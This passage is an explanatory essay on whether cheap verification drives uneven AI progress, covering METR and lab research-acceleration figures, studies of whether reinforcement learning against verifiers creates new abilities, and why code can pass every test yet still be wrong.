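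All this is evidence that models are worse at judgment than at coding. To tell whether they are also improving more slowly at judgment, we would need comparable scores from at least two dates. For the evaluation-design task, METR could measure the rate of improvement by comparing later scores with the November result.

### OpenAI's internal results

OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work, where nobody chose the tasks because they were easy to grade. Its first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), measured how uneven the agents' performance was.

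In October, agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

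At first sight, checkability would suggest a different order. A program can test serving code quite thoroughly by comparing the new code's output with the old code's and measuring speed and memory use. Monitoring a training run means noticing that a curve looks odd and deciding whether it matters, which seems to depend much more on judgment.

One can still fit the figures to Wei's rule. A failing training run often gives clear signals, such as a crash or a sudden jump in error. Some faults in serving code appear only on many machines under real traffic, so a full check is slow and expensive, whereas Wei's rule requires checks that are fast and easy to run in large numbers.

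A test at Anthropic gives this reading some support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Making code faster is also a large part of work on serving systems, but Anthropic's test uses a small, self-contained program with the goal and the checks fixed in advance. The two companies' models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that being able to check a result in principle doesn't help much unless the check comes with the task.

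Another possible explanation is that monitoring tasks are easier than serving tasks. Success rates at one date can't rule this out, and they don't show which kind of task has improved faster. The rise from 23% to 46% measures progress, but only for all the two-to-four-hour tasks combined.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to criticize benchmarks more broadly. An extrapolation of METR's horizons to September 1, 2026, gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal data, and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes he estimates for Google. He attributes the difference to how evaluators select tasks. They need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, so they choose well-defined ones and leave out messier real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure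 AI performance*, likewise notes that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, easily verified tasks.

A factor of 133 overstates the effect of the selection, though the selection is real. Real work includes tasks that nobody could finish as set, such as when a machine is down or a request makes no sense. If more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks are like that, no model can reach 80% on them. Naam addresses this objection in an addendum. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would finish the same task sooner, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company than in METR's suite. The 26.7 hours is also extrapolated from a different index of benchmark scores.

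METR accepts the main point. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

### Other explanations for uneven progress

Coding and mathematics have more in common than cheap checks, and at least four other causes could have produced much of the same record.

Developers have put great effort into training models to code. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR measures the kind of task that developers are actively trying to make models better at. Code is attractive for training because it is easy to check, but developers have other reasons to choose it. Their own staff write code every day, notice where a model fails, and benefit directly when it gets better. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.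 A company that relies this much on a model's code would work hard to improve it even if code were hard to check.

Customers' willingness to pay is a related cause of progress, and Karpathy added economic value to his account in 2026. Developers pay to build practice tasks, run attempts and fix broken verifiers where they expect a return. AI can therefore make little progress on a perfectly checkable puzzle because nobody needs it solved.

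Data coverage also differs between fields. A model trained on public code repositories has learned a lot about programming before any reinforcement learning starts, and its training data may include some of the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, one of the collections METR draws on, have solutions that can be found in training data. The effect of data coverage is especially hard to separate from that of checkability because the same repositories supply both the examples and the tests.

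Another factor is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Better pretraining should help with nearly everything, including tasks no program can check. It also makes verifiers more useful. With the same problems and verifier, a pretrained model that succeeds on 20% of attempts instead of 1% gets about ten times as many groups of attempts it can learn from.

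So "how much" has no single answer, even in principle. When two causes multiply each other's effects, any division of the result between them is arbitrary. One can still ask what would happen if one cause changed while the others stayed fixed, and on that question the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where it predicts fast progress | A case that would tell it from checkability |
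|---|---|---|
| Choice of training domain | Wherever developers spend most effort | A checkable task that nobody trains on |
| Economic value | Work that customers will pay for | A checkable puzzle with no market |
| Data coverage | Fields with many public worked examples | A checkable task in a new or obscure field |
| Better pretraining | Most tasks at once | An uncheckable task that improves before reinforcement learning begins |

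Outsiders can rarely find clean examples of these cases because the possible causes tend to occur together. Software, for example, is more checkable, more lucrative, better documented and more heavily trained on than obituary writing. To separate the causes, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each developer spent on each kind of task, how many practice problems it had, and how the model scored before and after training. Developers treat most of this information as a trade secret.

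Even an evaluator with access to a company's internal evidence may be unable to publish much of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it all might not have settled the question either.

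A developer could run the experiment privately. They would choose several kinds of task that one base model already solves equally often, give each kind the same number of training attempts, and vary only the quality of the check.

### Could anyone refute Wei's rule?

Verifiability has no unit of measurement, and Wei's rule includes no weights for its five properties. In OpenAI's figures, agents did badly on serving code, which a supporter of the rule can explain by how hard it is to check such code fully under real traffic. If the agents had done well, the supporter could have pointed to the code's tests and speed measurements instead. Because the rule could have explained either result, the actual one is only weak evidence for it.

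Waiting can never disprove Wei's prediction that AI will eventually solve every solvable, easily verified task, because the prediction has no deadline and a task that stays unsolved may not be solvable.

Wei's main evidence, the run of solved benchmarks, is also partly circular, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can mark easily. Naam complains of this selection. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, nearly all solved ones will be too, whatever caused the progress. The solved benchmarks would support Wei's argument only if a good number of hard-to-verify benchmarks had stayed unsolved for longer. METR's judgment tasks begin to provide that comparison.

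None of this makes the rule false or empty. Its mechanism is well understood, and a more specific version would be easy to test. Someone could score a hundred tasks on Wei's five properties before seeing any results, then track progress on them for two years. If the hard-to-verify tasks improved as fast as the others for the same effort, that would be strong evidence against the rule. It would also count against the rule if developers worked for years on a valuable task with a fast, cheap and accurate check, starting with models that sometimes passed it, and made no progress.

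### Do the gains carry over to uncheckable tasks?

Verifiers could drive progress far beyond the tasks they check if practice at those tasks also improved everything else. Anthropic took roughly that view in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company wrote that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success at open-ended tasks, had "so far followed the same curve", and that it had not yet seen the curve bend.

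The philosopher Toby Ord replied that models improve less on tasks that no program can check, and that their performance on these tasks may level off lower. If models only improve less with each round of training, they will still master these tasks later, but if their performance levels off lower, they may never do them as well as they write code.

Anthropic's best figures concern its coding agent, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the share of each type of task at which the agent succeeded:

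| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

Open-ended problems gained the most, even after accounting for the easier types having less room to improve. The odds of success (successes per failure) grew at least twelvefold for open-ended problems, but only a little more than doubled for trivial ones. On its face, this is the opposite of what Ord expects.

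But a task can be open-ended and still have a checkable outcome. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tried settings one by one until it found the cause, finishing in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. Nobody had told it how to proceed, but it could tell at every step whether the jobs still crashed. Ord's doubt is about work without that kind of feedback. The grading is also indirect, because a second Claude model decides whether each session succeeded. It counts a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so a mistake the user didn't notice could pass.

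Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring judgment. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had followed an unhelpful lead. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out then chose between the human's step and the AI's. It chose the AI's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

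That is progress on something no simple program can check, but the evidence is thin. With 129 cases, each score has a sampling error of eight or nine percentage points either way. Anthropic also chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so, as it acknowledges, the test does not compare human and AI judgment on equal terms.

It is also unclear what "the same curve" means across these measures, because speedups and win rates have no common scale on which to compare their slopes. A speedup can grow from 3 to 52 and keep rising, but a win rate can't pass 100%, and a rise from 51% to 64% may reflect a small or large improvement.

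In Anthropic's most ambitious example, people turned a research question into a checkable one. The company asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers defined a floor (how well the weak supervisor does alone) and a ceiling (how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers). Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company deploys. Once people had defined the score, the agents were searching for ways to raise it, which AI was already known to do well.

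In the same post, Anthropic concedes that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals, and that the judgment of a great researcher may not come from more computing power and data. It argues that this may matter less than people suppose, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The disagreement with Ord is therefore partly about how much of research consists of steps whose success can be seen quickly.

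Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a view closer to Ord's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. After METR's update, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness at open-ended work did not surprise him, and that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

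Whether the chasm between software and other domains is growing depends on how one measures it. METR reports that other domains have shown exponential trends similar to the one for software, but with different horizons. If models have a ten-hour horizon in software and a one-hour horizon in another field, and both double every 3.6 months, then a year later the horizons are about 100 hours and 10 hours. The gap has grown from 9 hours to 90, but the second field is still 12 months behind the first. Kapoor and his co-authors could be right about the gap in hours while Anthropic is right that the curves have the same shape.

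However, METR could score the tasks in every domain it compared, so its finding may not extend to work like designing an evaluation. METR could test this by asking each new generation of models to design an evaluation and having the same researchers score the designs without knowing which model wrote them. If progress on uncheckable work is only delayed, useful designs should begin to appear within a year or two. If such work has the lower ceiling Ord describes, scores should stop rising while the software horizon continues to double.

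## Does training against a verifier create new abilities?

A model that scores higher after RLVR may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The difference matters for forecasts. If training mostly improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit on what models can do, and verifiers only help them reach it. If training adds abilities, more of it could take models past that limit. In the small open models that outside researchers can examine, most of the gain has been in reliability, though newer studies also find some new abilities.

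### Why the test uses hundreds of attempts

The score on a single attempt, pass@1, rises in both cases. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. They often set k to 128 or more, because a model with that many attempts will usually solve any problem it can solve occasionally.

Suppose a base model (one that has only been pretrained) solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training against a verifier, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

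| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model looks ten times better when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more problems when each gets a hundred. If training had made new problems solvable, the trained model would have stayed ahead at a hundred attempts too.

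To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When k = n, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 1.2%. Saying that a model "could not solve" a problem therefore means that it succeeds too rarely for that many attempts to show it. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a right answer.

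### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on a wide range of open models. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME. They also tested programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

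They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores over the course of training on 821 held-out problems of the same kind and on MATH-500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
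| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised held-out pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the starting model had not, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

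Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR produces no fundamentally new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their evidence that it adds little is stronger than their evidence that it narrows this range. One of the six training algorithms they tried, Reinforce++, scored 0.5 or 0.6 points above the base model on all three problem sets with 256 attempts per problem.

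A small model can get past its old limit through distillation, which means training on worked solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every number of attempts per problem that Yue and colleagues tested, so the model's size did not set the limit. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model training on its own attempts rarely tries anything that pretraining has not already made likely, and that when it does, the result is usually nonsense that earns no reward.

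### Random rewards that raised scores

If training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
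|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues trace much of this gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, though it could not run the code and only predicted the output. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training raised the share of solutions with code above 90%, even when the rewards were random. The researchers also got part of the gain without training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score by 15 points.

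Random rewards don't favour Python, so something else in the algorithm must. Shao and colleagues identify GRPO's clipping term, which commonly limits changes in a token's probability to 20% either way. If the model chose a token with probability 0.9, random penalties can push that probability down only to 0.72 before clipping stops them, but random rewards can never push it to the upper limit of 1.08, since no probability exceeds 1. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which strengthens the model's habits. When clipping was disabled, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

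Strengthening a model's habit helps only if the habit leads to more correct answers. Most of the Llama and OLMo models in the study wrote no code. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers left these models' scores flat or lowered them in nearly every case.

Another explanation is that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark published after the model, it reproduced none. They then generated long arithmetic expressions that no training set could contain. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the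 model, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and inverted rewards made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a later analysis of the model's internal layers, also describes random rewards as activating memorised answers.

Habit and memory could both have contributed to the gain, and in either case the model learned nothing new from the coin-toss rewards. A large rise in pass@1 is therefore poor evidence of learning, especially on a Qwen model and an old benchmark. Accurate rewards may work differently. When correct answers were rewarded, Shao and colleagues saw the model use code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which they take as a sign of real learning.

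### Longer and broader training

*ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries, and it attributes the earlier results to short training. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration began. The ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

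Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell further the longer they trained, which seems to count against this reply. But their 450 steps, at 128 problems per step, went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, which is different from training for a long time on a large and varied set.

The number of attempts during training also matters. When Yue and colleagues raised it from 8 to 32 per problem, pass@128 improved but remained below the base model's. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently improved pass@k in tests with 1,024 attempts per problem, and attributes this to a different base model and more attempts during training.

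Developers of larger models seldom publish the comparison that would help answer this question. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the larger model's score on a programming benchmark rises from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7. Each score is an average over three attempts, so, like pass@1, it would rise whether the models had learned to solve new problems or had become more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time.

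### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a set of 1,024 random guesses has a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model may therefore score higher on pass@k at large k because it produces many different answers.

Wen and colleagues use a measure called CoT-Pass@K (for "chain of thought"), which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller language model judged each one several times. The base model caught up as usual when only the answer had to be correct, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when the reasoning had to be correct too. The 2025 result is more persuasive because the base model predates that exam. The difference was less clear on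 two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

They also offer a proof that rewarding only the final answer favours good reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, for sound attempts and about −0.4 for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

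The proof is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because it explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent once a model already produces some. If the 20% were zero, the training would have no sound reasoning to reinforce. The case for new ability rests on the AIME measurements, which depend on an AI judge. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on only some of the hardest problems.

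Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that their 7-billion-parameter base model solved, they found at least one valid argument in five of six clear cases, though this is a small sample from a different model. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. But Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), in which the trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark, so the evidence from code is also mixed.

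### Gains hidden by losses

A fall in pass@256 is a net figure, and it can hide problems that the model has newly learned to solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 others. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256 became solvable early in training. A larger number of previously solvable ones dropped out later, so the total went down. (Part of this traffic is chance. A problem with a steady success rate of 0.3% will show no success in 256 attempts almost half the time.)

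They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion, so more practice on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256. But the practice makes the model favour a few solutions, and it can lose the unusual ones that other problems need. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

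Chen and colleagues trained models only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when every attempt at a problem fails, but they gave each failure a reward of −1, which makes those wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for alternatives. This raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. By that measure, a refined version solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. On three other benchmarks it only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters.

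Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the same mixture while controlling all of the models' training data. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then on worked examples, and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already tended to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@1 kept rising during reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and improved more with additional pretraining.

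*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) presents a theorem meant to settle the dispute. The theorem treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of problems, strategy B always solves the other 30%, and the base model picks either with equal probability. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training makes it choose A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but the chance of solving a B problem in one attempt falls from 50% to 10%. With ten attempts, the base model solves 99.9% of problems and the trained one about 90%.

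Under the theorem's assumptions, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve. The main assumption is that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, and Liu shows that the conclusion can fail when strategies overlap. The theorem also assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not how well the strategy works. It therefore cannot show whether training also improves strategies or creates new ones.

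### When dependable steps add up to a new ability

Learning a new ability is harder to distinguish from becoming more reliable when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a solution needs 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 13% of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves a problem that would have seemed beyond its ability in any practical test. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the emergence of new abilities in RLVR to this kind of improvement in individual steps.

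The simpler account fits trivia questions well, because answering them involves few steps that training could improve. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models recalled facts much more readily after reinforcement learning, but their advantage over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly made facts the models already held easier to recall.

It is less certain whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills in the first place. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a good deal if the models had already seen two-part examples, but did not help if they had only learned each skill separately. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

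Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than any in training, and problems that arranged the arithmetic in ways absent from training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

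Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the models could already do before reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard for the model but not out of reach. If so, experiments on material that a model has already mastered, or cannot begin to solve, would find no new ability.

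### What solutions to open problems show

In July 2026, work by Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. No one had published such a map before, so the model could not have recalled it from its training data. AI systems can evidently produce new mathematics, but this example may not settle whether training against a verifier creates new abilities.

But the result does not show which stage of training made this possible. Saying that a base model already "contains" a solution means only that the model has some small probability of producing it, which can be true even of a solution no human has written down. RLVR might have raised that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, or it might have added a way of working that the base model lacked. The finished counterexample would look the same in both cases. Checking a counterexample also takes so little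 time that a developer could go through a great many failed attempts to find one that works, so one success is little evidence of how dependable the model was.

To find out, someone would have to give the same problem to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and at least as many attempts. Only the developer has that version, and Anthropic has not published the details of how it trained Fable. The model's pretraining data must also predate the announcement, because the answer could be in a later model's training data.

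## How can work pass every check and still be wrong?

In most of the experiments on new abilities, an attempt counts as a success if it passes a check. For code, the check is usually a test suite, and many different programs can pass the same suite even if only some of them are correct.

Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years, and the function returns true for every year divisible by 4. It passes tests on 1996, 2004, 2019 and 2023, but it is wrong about 1900. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

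Passing four tests still leaves many possible wrong functions. The calendar's pattern repeats every 400 years, so consider only functions that answer yes or no for each year of one cycle. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ such functions, and 2³⁹⁶ of them, about 10¹¹⁹, pass all four tests, but only one is correct. Testing works as well as it does because most of the others are absurd, and nobody trying to solve the task would write them. "Divisible by 4" is harder to catch because it is a sensible rule that fails for only 3 years in 400.

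### What testing can show

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. A single test on 1900 proves the leap-year function wrong, however many tests it has passed on other years.

Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show such a mechanism to be correct without looking at how it is built.

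*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's saying: if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing every one of them does prove it correct. Faster computers have made this practical in some cases. At a billion checks a second, fully testing Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months, though fully testing the multiplication of two 64-bit numbers would still take about 10²² years. For the leap-year function, correct answers for 400 consecutive years would prove it correct only for those years. To conclude that it is correct for all years, one must also read the code to confirm that its answer depends only on a year's place in the 400-year cycle.

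Another program cannot do the reading in every case. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

The proof shows that such a checker could do something known to be impossible. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. Take any program A, and build a new program that runs A and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input only if A finishes, so the checker could also tell whether A finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can do this for every program.

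Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that handles every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct, and a proof checker can confirm the proof. For the leap-year function, such a proof takes a few lines. Tools can also avoid the theorem's limit by handling only restricted kinds of program or by sometimes returning "don't know". *The Verification Horizon* cites the theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic, but most failures in practice happen because there are too few tests or because nobody stated what the program should do. Even if a checker could decide any property, someone would still have to choose the right property to check.

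### Chosen tests and random tests

A tester who has no idea where an error might be could pick years at random. Each random year has a 3/400 chance of exposing the faulty function, so n tests all miss the error with probability (1 − 3/400)ⁿ. For 50 tests, that is about 69%. Reducing this to 5% takes about 398 tests, almost as many as testing each year of the 400-year cycle once, which is certain to find the error.

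A tester who reads the rule needs only four tests, because the rule divides years into four groups:

| Group | Years in each 400 | Example | Does "divisible by 4" get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divisible by 4 | 300 | 2023 | Yes |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 96 | 2024 | Yes |
| Divisible by 100 but not by 400 | 3 | 1900 | No |
| Divisible by 400 | 1 | 2000 | Yes |

About 99% of random tests fall in the first two groups and repeat what the first few tests already showed. Edge cases reveal more because they test the points where the program's behaviour has to change, and a programmer can easily forget such a change or put it in the wrong place.

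Even well-chosen tests don't prove that a function is correct. A function that treats 2000 and every later century year as a leap year, but no earlier century year, passes all four tests and fails on 2100. The tester also has to know which edge cases to test. If a model that has never learned the century rule writes both the function and its tests, it will probably leave out 1900 or include it with the wrong expected answer.

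A shared misunderstanding of this kind may explain some of the failures in one study covered by *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies. In that study, researchers used AI-written tests to screen AI-written patches before running the benchmark's hidden tests. Among the patches that passed the AI-written tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the hidden ones.

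*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that the choice of tests matters more than their number. Its system, EvalPlus, added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions with an average of about ten tests each. EvalPlus had ChatGPT write around 30 awkward inputs per task, then made many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. It discarded inputs the function was never meant to handle and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. With an average of 764 tests per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

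They then cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, keeping tests that ran different branches of the reference solution, caught planted bugs, or had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller suite, so the suite still caught nearly all the errors that 764 tests had caught. Tests chosen only to run every branch, about 11 per task, caught far fewer errors and gave GPT-4 a score of 86.0%. A test can run a faulty line of code and still miss the fault if the code happens to produce the right output for that input.

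### Four sources of false positives

The leap-year function passed because nobody tested a century year. Untested inputs are also common in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for quality. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the developers' own fixes, such as reversing a condition, to see whether the tests would fail. In 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered fix still passed every test. A language model had screened out changes that didn't affect behaviour, but it may have missed a few. The result doesn't show how often AI agents make such mistakes.

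Li and colleagues examined 77 of those tasks to find out why the altered fixes passed the tests. In 43, the tests covered too few inputs. For example, one fix had to send several encryption settings to another program, but the test checked only one. In 15, the tests did not run one of the paths through the changed code, and in 13 they checked the output too loosely. One test of the web framework Django was meant to check a function that returns page objects, but it converted each page to a plain list before comparing, so a function that returned plain lists would also have passed.

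More tests of the same kind do not help with requirements that nobody wrote down. Consider three programs that each return the right answer on every ordinary test:

- A login function inserts whatever the user types into a database command. It works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type a command of their own.
- A function computes the hundredth Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it) by recalculating all the earlier ones again and again. It is quick for the tenth number but would need about 10²¹ steps for the hundredth.
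- A leap-year function consists of a list of ten thousand years with an answer beside each. Its answers are right, but no colleague would want to maintain it.

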